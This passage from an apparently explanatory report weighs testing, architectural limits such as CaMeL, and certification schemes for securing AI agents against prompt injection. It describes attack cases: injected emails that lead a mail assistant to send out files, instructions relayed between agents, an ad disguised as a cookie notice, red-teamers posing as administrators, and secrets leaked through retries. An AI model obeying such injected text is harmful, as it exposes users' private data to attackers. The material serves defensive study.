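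Although Karger and Schell had broken Multics's security, they thought that improvements had made it fit for a relatively benign environment. OpenBSD's developers also made progress on their old flaws, although it took years, so the history doesn't show that penetrate and patch must always fail.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, takes security to mean that certain bad outcomes will not happen. A single break-in can show that a system is not secure, but no observation can ever confirm that it is, because the claim covers an open-ended future.

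If testing can never show a system to be secure, nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. To refute "any assistant without this filter is insecure", someone would have to point to a secure assistant that lacks the filter, but nobody can observe that an assistant is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who considers longer passwords necessary can always reply that the break-in hasn't happened yet.

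Sceptics of red-teaming often predict that somebody will eventually break any given agent. This prediction has the same problem, because a successful attack would confirm it but no number of years without one could count against it. The prediction may well be true, but sceptics who want to test it have to specify a time period, and preferably an attacker too.

Claims that a set of defences is sufficient are easier to test. If a developer claims that the assistant resists any outsider who sends it up to 200 emails this year, one outsider who succeeds refutes the claim. If many capable testers try and fail, that gives some reason to believe the claim but does not prove it. The logical argument therefore rules out using tests to establish that no attack exists, but tests can still support a claim about how often attacks succeed, as long as the developer states the attacker, the budget and the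 period.

### Too many inputs to try

If a developer could try every possible input, enough times to allow for randomness, testing would come close to showing that a system is secure. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, notes that real systems have a finite number of possible prompts, because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. But the largest windows hold about a library shelf of text, and Vassilev concludes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits.

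Even very short messages are too numerous to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-word messages. A tester who had checked a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the messages are gibberish, but the tester couldn't safely skip those, because an attack doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

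Engineers can sometimes prove that a system works correctly even when it has too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but engineers can prove that it always adds correctly by reasoning from its design, as Dijkstra recommended. Nobody knows how to prove a claim like "the model never obeys a malicious email", because the model consists of billions of learned numbers and a proof would also need a precise definition of a malicious email. The ordinary code around the model is easier to reason about, so a developer might well be able to prove that the sending tool rejects outside addresses.

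Testing a random sample of messages, as pollsters survey a random sample of voters, would not show that the assistant is secure either, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one in 10²⁰ of the twenty-word messages gets past the assistant. Any random sample a developer could feasibly test would almost certainly contain none of them, yet there would be 10⁴⁰ for an attacker to find, and a clever search might find one in an afternoon. Testers therefore have to search as attackers do, and if they find nothing, that is evidence only about attackers who search no better than they did.

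### Vassilev's proof

Neither argument rules out that some developer has built a perfectly secure agent but can't show that it is secure. Vassilev's theorem would rule that out if it established that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it, which is how NIST's announcement and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describe the result.

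The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million zeros by repeating "0". A program that prints a million random digits almost certainly cannot be much shorter than the digits themselves.

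Vassilev begins with a policy and the set of all prompts that the policy blocks. If prompts can be any length, the set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. He also assumes a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument then has five steps:

1. Choose a large number *n*, say 1,000,000. For each blocked prompt, consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
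2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a search program. It goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with short ones, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt. It then prints that prompt and stops.
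4. The search program is short. It takes about 20 bits to write down the number 1,000,000, and the rest of the program is the same for every *n*. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many.

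This much is essentially Chaitin's theorem applied to prompts, and it is correct if the checker is reliable and a program can list the blocked prompts.

### Why the proof does not reach jailbreaks

Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release forbidden information. The statements that the checker cannot prove are about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt defeats the guardrails. Vassilev also defines the prompts in the proof as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so they don't defeat the guardrails.

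When he introduces the checker, he does mention a more relevant statement: that the policy deems a given prompt unacceptable. If nobody could prove statements of that kind, it might be a problem for guardrails. But the proof doesn't use this statement, and using it would be hard because the search program in step 3 must already be able to tell which prompts are in the blocked set.

A guard that refuses every prompt shows the gap in the proof. It needs only one rule, and no prompt can get past it. Yet all five steps of the proof apply to it, since it blocks infinitely many prompts and the checker still can't prove how long their shortest programs are. The steps are therefore compatible with a guard that nobody can beat. Such a guard is useless, so a sound theorem would have to account for usefulness. It might establish that any guard that allows a certain share of legitimate requests must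 also allow some attacks.

Vassilev's informal discussion contains a better starting point for such a theorem. He gives the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from someone interested in history, an academic cryptographer or a criminal. If a historian and a thief both type this, a guard that has only the text of the request can't give the historian a full answer without giving the thief the same one. This limit is real, and proving it doesn't require Gödel's theorems. But it is weaker than the theorem is supposed to be, because a guard could also use information about who is asking, or the system could describe past attacks and leave out the instructions.

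Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems with finite context windows, and its proof has an additional problem. If only finitely many prompts are blocked, programs of *n* bits or fewer might be able to print all of them, and the statement in step 1 would then be false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker accepts no proof, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove. If the policy blocks enough prompts, he could avoid the problem by choosing an *n* well above the length of the search program and well below the size of the context window, but the result would still be about program length. With a finite window, somebody with unlimited time could also try every prompt, so the number of prompts prevents a complete check in practice.

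The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. As of early October, no one seems to have published a criticism or defence of the step from program length to jailbreaks. Vassilev's conclusion may still be true. Attackers have broken so many guardrails that it would be unwise to assume any current set is unbeatable. But that is a generalisation from experience, and a future system could be an exception.

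### Certifying every safe program, or only safe ones

A different theorem deals directly with safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code, whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper can approve a program only with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

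In principle, it is easy to certify that an unsafe program is unsafe. The gatekeeper runs it until it opens the safe and records the step at which it did. Certifying that a program is safe can be much harder. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. A certificate that this program is safe would therefore prove Goldbach's conjecture.

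The general result follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then opens the safe. This program is harmless exactly when the computation never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify all harmless programs, and only those, could therefore identify every computation that never ends, and Turing's result implies that no procedure can do this.

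Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A reliable rulebook therefore never certifies it, and the program searches forever without doing any harm. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. Unlike in Vassilev's proof, the statement that the rulebook cannot establish is about safety itself.

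But the theorem rules out only a gatekeeper that approves *every* safe program. A gatekeeper can still approve *only* safe programs if it rejects some safe ones too. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is a gatekeeper that approves only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A more useful example is the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

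How many safe programs the gatekeeper rejects depends on the programs and on the rule. Pérez-Acle measured this on all possible machines of a very simple type. A gatekeeper that approved only machines that did not contain the forbidden operation never approved an unsafe one. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

The difficulty also changes if programs have a time limit, because a gatekeeper can then run each one until the time is up in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because someone can write a program that computes the gatekeeper's verdict and then does the opposite.

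Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. He then tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program designed to defeat it, with time limits of up to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full limit judged correctly every time. Agents show a similar contrast between static test sets and adaptive attacks.

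The theorem is most relevant to coding agents, which write programs in general-purpose languages. The mail assistant calls only three fixed tools, so a gatekeeper could check each call against a short list. The theorem also doesn't address whether a malicious email can persuade a model to write a harmful program.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable general systems infallibly, completely and in a feasible amount of time. His argument draws on Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that correctly judges the behaviour of every possible program. A developer certifying one agent has a narrower problem, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm could in principle solve it for a fixed, finite system, though it might take far too long. He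 also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified system will remain safe after it modifies itself. Developers face a more ordinary form of this problem whenever they release an update, because a proof about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

### What a developer can still claim

Suppose testers put the mail assistant through ten rounds of red-teaming and found fewer successful attacks each time. The developer still can't conclude that no attack exists. It might reasonably say the assistant has become harder to attack, though Herley thinks even claims of improvement need care.

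If people who use a security measure suffer less harm than people who don't, that is good evidence that the measure works. If both groups suffer equally, its supporters can always explain why it might still work. The measure may matter only in an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. For an attack that affects one user in a million each year, Herley estimates that researchers would have to observe millions of users for several years. Any of these explanations may be correct, but if supporters can always use one of them, no result will ever count against the measure.

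Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the mail assistant, the developer might predict that if 50 testers who haven't seen the earlier attacks each send 200 emails to both the old and the new version, they will obtain files from the new version less than half as often. Because the test could prove this prediction wrong, a good result would be some evidence that the measure works. Herley criticises the condition "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as too elastic. A promise to resist all but such attackers would be much less informative, because the developer could describe anyone who succeeded as sufficiently motivated.

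Without conditions like these, Herley expects defences to accumulate, because every new attack is a reason to add a filter and no observation is accepted as a reason to remove one. Developers of agents have an advantage over people who set password rules, because they can switch off one filter and repeat the attacks on an otherwise identical system. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with and without an extra filter. The filter did not reduce the number of broken coding tasks, so if Anthropic had predicted that it would, it would have had to report that the prediction failed. The filter might still stop attacks that the test didn't include.

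## The case for limiting what the agent can do

Testing can't rule out that some email will deceive the mail assistant, but ordinary code that checks outgoing addresses could stop a deceived assistant from sending a file outside the company. Some researchers conclude that security has to come from code like this, which runs outside the model and limits what the agent can do, and that red teams should focus on testing whether those limits hold.

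Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted code generator and tells operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this assumption into a design principle. It requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects, so an agent that meets this standard doesn't need to recognise attacks.

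### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the most closely studied design of this kind. CaMeL develops the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and let only one read untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together. A "privileged" model receives the trusted user request and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and extracts the details the plan needs, such as an email address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the results.

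The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels.

Suppose the employee asks which of her unread emails are urgent, and one of them is the stranger's request for her tax documents. An ordinary assistant that falls for the email finds the documents and sends them.

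With CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan before anything opens the mail:

1. Fetch the unread emails.
2. Have the quarantined model pick out the urgent ones.
3. Show the result to the employee.

The stranger's email reaches only the quarantined model. Even if the email deceives that model completely, the model can only return a wrong answer, because the plan has no step that searches files or sends anything.

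The labels matter when the task involves sending data. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the budget to her colleague Priya, at the address in Priya's latest email, and an attacker has inserted text into that email. The quarantined model might then return the attacker's address. Without a policy to stop it, the plan would run as written and send the budget to the attacker. The interpreter's labels record that the address came from an email and that only certain people may read the budget, so a policy that restricts files to their permitted readers blocks the message.

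*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimated how often a fixed plan is enough to stop an attack, using the 144 combinations of user task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, a legitimate plan could contain everything the attacker needed, so the defence depended on the labels and policies.

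### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of that program runs, but it can't add a branch. Second, the interpreter enforces the chosen policy on every call.

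The claim is that CaMeL blocks every attack in a stated class, however persuasive the injected text is and however many emails the attacker sends. This depends on CaMeL's interpreter working correctly, and Garby and colleagues point out that there is no mathematical proof that it does. They proved a related guarantee for agents written in their own programming language and had a computer check the proof.

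In tests, CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

But one of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. A score of zero on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a guarantee or just happens to resist these particular attacks, so the reason to expect CaMeL to resist other injections is its design rather than its score.

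CaMeL's restrictions also reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, it completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while the rival system completed 59 and also kept attack success low. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, so the result may understate its performance. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With policy checks on, it succeeded in 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off.

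An agent with a fixed plan completes fewer tasks, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before reading any data. If the employee tells the mail assistant to "do whatever the accountant's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps because they depend on the email's contents.

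Agents that operate a computer screen have this problem at almost every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for situations that might come up, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without these restrictions, the restricted version completed 31 on the first try and 62 within five tries. Reaching 62 in practice would require someone to tell which try worked.

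### Simpler limits

Developers can get some of this protection without building an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned email |
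| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Change the text behind the reference |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program before the agent reads outside data | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action, but not the later reply |

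The most restrictive patterns suit narrow jobs. A customer-service agent that only links people to their last order or the password page can work as an action selector. The mail assistant can't, because it has to read mail to summarise it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

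The mail assistant can read untrusted mail, access private data, and send messages to outsiders. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, but this fails if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. Removing its access to private data would defeat its purpose. Requiring the employee to approve messages to anyone outside a trusted list keeps the most functions, but the defence then depends partly on the employee's judgement.

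NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the limits missing from working agents that the company's red team examined over six months. The most common failure was that agents with one person's credentials took orders from anyone on the internal network. Other agents could run arbitrary code, connect freely to the internet, or read passwords and access tokens stored as plain text. Instead of setting such limits, developers had often relied on written instructions to the model, sometimes with a second model to judge its actions. The testers regularly got past these by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging.

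A second model also has trouble judging ordinary software development commands. Running a project's tests or installing a package can execute an attacker's code if the attacker controls the files involved, even though the command looks harmless. NVIDIA therefore recommends running such commands in a sandbox, with a short list of permitted commands and network addresses.

Limits on network connections made the red team's work slower and less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent and restart whenever it began to refuse. They could still persuade agents to reveal credentials in the chat. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep long-lived credentials where the agent can't read them and issue short-lived ones for specific tasks. The post gives no success rates, so it shows which mistakes recur but not how much security each fix adds.

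### What enforced limits leave out

An attacker can do harm through actions the user wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can make the schedule in the email false.

Garby and colleagues found an example with a larger tradeoff when they tested their own agent. The agent lets a plan explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted when a task requires it, and it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. An agent that couldn't trust the file would have blocked the attack, but it couldn't have paid a genuine bill either. CaMeL's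 threat model excludes this kind of attack.

Some plans give the attacker too many choices. When a task required CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the attacker could select tools by writing in the file. The plan stayed fixed, but with policy checks off it restricted almost nothing. Foerster and colleagues disguised an on-screen advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for closing such notices. Checking the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack.

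Even an agent that takes no outside action can mislead its user. The mail assistant's summary might falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the employee might then pay the thief herself. Meta says its rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's reply, though in this example the misinformation could be costly.

Policies can also be wrong or incomplete. A rule that allows files to go to any company address would let the assistant send salary records to the whole staff. CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time, which makes some requirements hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts a plan into a map of its possible states and uses a program called a model checker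 to examine every path before any tool runs. If a path violates the policy, the planner can revise the plan. CaMeLoT handles loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. People still have to write the right policy, because CaMeLoT can only show that a plan obeys the one it is given.

The enforcing code may have flaws too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss information revealed by a step that did not run. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but the interpreter marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. They also found that when a policy blocks a run, code the interpreter doesn't track tries again. Each block can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

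Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an injected instruction could pass from one agent to another and be followed, even though each agent used CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Both agents treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

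Their repaired version sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by only another 3.2 points on average. It still uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it can miss the same information from steps that did not run.

People who are asked to approve an agent's actions may not check them carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists users who blindly confirm a warning among the ways its rule can fail. If the employee approves 40 harmless drafts a day, she may not read the next one carefully.

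### Agents that need broad permissions

Developers who rely on repeated rounds of red-teaming can reply that people want agents for the tasks that strict limits rule out. A browser agent like OpenAI's Atlas may need to read pages from strangers, use accounts the user has logged into, and send or buy things, so it has all three of Meta's properties. Developers give many agents a general command tool because building a separate tool for every job would take much longer. If an agent has to stop for approval at each step, users might as well do the task themselves.

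Supporters of limits concede much of this. Meta says its rule will be hard to apply to some uses that are in high demand, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer any reliable guarantees, so they argue that developers should build more specialised ones. A company committed to a general-purpose agent will instead conclude that it has to keep making the model harder to deceive.

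The reply is strongest for tasks where each step depends on what the agent has just read, such as open-ended web research. It is much weaker for the mail assistant, which rarely needs to send a file to an address it has never used. Limits may also hinder agents less as planners improve, since the strongest models lost the least performance on AssetOpsBench, although their advantage was less consistent on the modified AgentDojo tasks.

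Developers can combine limits on an agent's actions with iterative red-teaming. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, but its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also tells companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that security teams must keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. A developer could strictly limit payments and outgoing files, where mistakes are hard to reverse, and rely on repeated rounds of red-teaming for the rest.

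### How a strict limit changes a round

If nothing restricts the mail assistant's sending tool, testers have to look for an email that deceives the model. If the tool has a strict limit, they can test the limit directly by replacing the model with a script that makes any tool call they choose and trying to get a file out of the company. If the limit holds whatever the script does, it also holds for every email, provided the script can do everything the model could.

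The testers now look for ways around the limit. They might check whether an approved mailing list has outside members, whether the assistant can create a forwarding rule, or whether a link in a message can carry private data to another website. NVIDIA's findings suggest checking whether a coding agent can write to a configuration file that another program later executes. Some of these checks have few enough cases for testers to try them all.

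Fixes to such limits are also more likely to last. If the address check has a bug, the developer can fix it and add a permanent test, and replacing the language model doesn't undo the fix. Testers still have to review the new model's plans, since it might write one that lets a file's contents determine which tool the agent uses next.

Testers still need to try adaptive attacks on whatever the limits allow. In the banking tasks, they could concentrate on the 47 combinations where a legitimate plan might serve the attacker, and they should count a false summary or a misdirected payment as a successful attack even if every tool call obeyed the policy. If the defence includes human approval, the round has to include people too. For example, testers could mix malicious drafts into an ordinary day's work and count how many the employee approves.

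## The case for a limited, dated certificate

A company that wants to buy the mail assistant can't run all these tests itself, so it has to rely on somebody else's word. Supporters of certification think an outside tester can honestly vouch for an agent if the certificate is narrow enough. It would cover one version with one set of tools, against one kind of attacker with a stated budget. It would lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changed the assistant or somebody broke its security. The certificate would make the rate claim, and the tester might add a no-attack claim for the few actions that ordinary code controls.

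### How Common Criteria rates attackers

Governments have certified ordinary products in a similar way for decades. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, a licensed laboratory evaluates a product such as a smart card or a firewall, and a certification body issues the certificate. The laboratory looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. Whether the product passes depends on how strong an attacker it is supposed to resist.

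The standard calls this strength "attack potential". EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a guide to evaluating one family of products, bases it on five criteria: the time an attack takes, the equipment it needs, and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators give an attack points on each criterion and add them up.

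Suppose a competent attacker needs a week to write an email that gets the mail assistant to send a file. The attack scores one point for the week and three for the attacker's competence. It scores none for needing only public information, an ordinary computer and unlimited chances to send email, so the total is 4. An attack that takes an expert two months and requires confidential design documents scores 20.

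| Level | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if an attack scores |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 19 or less |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 24 or less |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same attacker, but evaluators mainly check public sources for known flaws at AVA_VAN.1 and also analyse the product's design at AVA_VAN.2. The 4-point email would make the assistant fail at every level. Many published prompt injections would probably score about as low, so an agent that relied only on its model's judgement might not earn any certificate.

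A product can also pass with a flaw the evaluators know about. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation assures resistance to Basic attackers and does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators only have to report the remaining flaws that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit.

An attack's score can fall even if the product doesn't change. Once someone publishes the expert's two-month attack, a beginner may be able to copy it in an afternoon, and the attack then scores close to zero. This is a good reason to put a date on a certificate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gave the period of validity its own chapter in its draft of a European scheme, and the scheme the EU adopted normally limits certificates to five years.

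A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory evaluated. A vendor that changes the product submits an analysis of what the change affects. The certification body can extend the certificate to the new version if the effect on security is minor. After a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier work.

These rules fit agents less well. An attack on a firewall usually either works or doesn't, but an attack on an agent may work once in 200 tries, so the certifier has to state a rate. Vendors can usually trace which parts of a program a change affects, but nobody can do this reliably for a retrained language model, because the retraining might alter its response to any email. A certifier would have to treat every new model as a major change and retest far more often than every five years.

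### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The closest equivalent for agents is AIUC-1, a standard with outside testing every quarter and certification every year. It includes more than 50 safeguards in six areas, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

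Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, first defines which agent it is assessing and reviews the system's architecture. Auditors then examine the company's controls, and testers attack the agent. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC-1 therefore certifies both the company's processes and the agent's test results. A buyer should ask about each separately, since a company can have excellent policies and still have an agent that follows instructions from unauthorized sources.

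Quarterly testing is frequent by the standards of Common Criteria, but a developer can replace the model at any time. A developer that did this a week after a test could sell the new version for almost three months using the old version's results. A certificate that lapsed with each new model would prevent this but require more tests.

### Assurance cases

Common Criteria and AIUC-1 give developers a list of requirements to meet. An assurance case is instead a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Safety engineers call it a safety case, and Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The format suits a limited certificate because the developer must show how a test result is supposed to support a claim about the real world.

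The UK AI Security Institute has published the most detailed example for AI, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help users do serious harm. As the Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, the developer first red-teams its safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer can test them separately and combine the results. It then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much that effort would discourage real misuse. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for example by paying outsiders to report attacks, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk rises too far.

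A developer who followed this example would claim a result, that risk stays below a level set in advance. The institute doesn't certify that claim and offers the example as one possible method. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is also recommended practice. It proposes five principles and comes with a template of questions. The example would need changes for the mail assistant, whose user is the victim. The developer could keep the effort estimate but would have to replace the uplift model with an estimate of what a thief could gain.

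In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. One source of evidence would be repeated red-teaming, in which OpenAI would have partly trained models attack the sandboxes that contain them and staff would close the gaps this exposes.

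Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how people would challenge each case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all related training immediately if a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

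This certifies a process, and OpenAI applies it to itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that carrying out the September list in full would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in the safety cases that researchers have proposed for AI alignment, and the AI Security Institute concedes that nobody yet knows the best way to write them.

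### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by running and documenting adversarial tests, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Compliance with the testing duty therefore shows only that testing took place, and a company could comply even if its testers broke the model repeatedly, provided it dealt adequately with any systemic risk.

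OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles its duties under the Act and under California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the EU reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations increase the risk. Either event would also be a sensible reason to end a certificate, but the reports cover OpenAI's models, and a small company may connect one to a mail tool that OpenAI has never seen.

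Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company did the testing it promised, but to certify how well a system resists attack, they would need an agreed way to measure resistance and a threshold to compare it with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found both missing when it reviewed OpenAI's proposals for US regulation. It concluded that policymakers would still have to develop most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions.

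### A specimen certificate

Nothing in these schemes prevents a tester from certifying a result for one agent. For the mail assistant, the certificate might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Mail assistant 4.2, with the model, standing instructions and filters in use on 1 October 2026 |
| Tools | Read the employee's mail, search her files, send messages in her name |
| Attacker | An outsider who can email the employee but can't see the assistant's other input |
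| Budget | 200 emails per task, after two weeks of practice on the attacker's own account |
| Successful attack | The assistant sends the attacker one of her files, or drafts a message that would |
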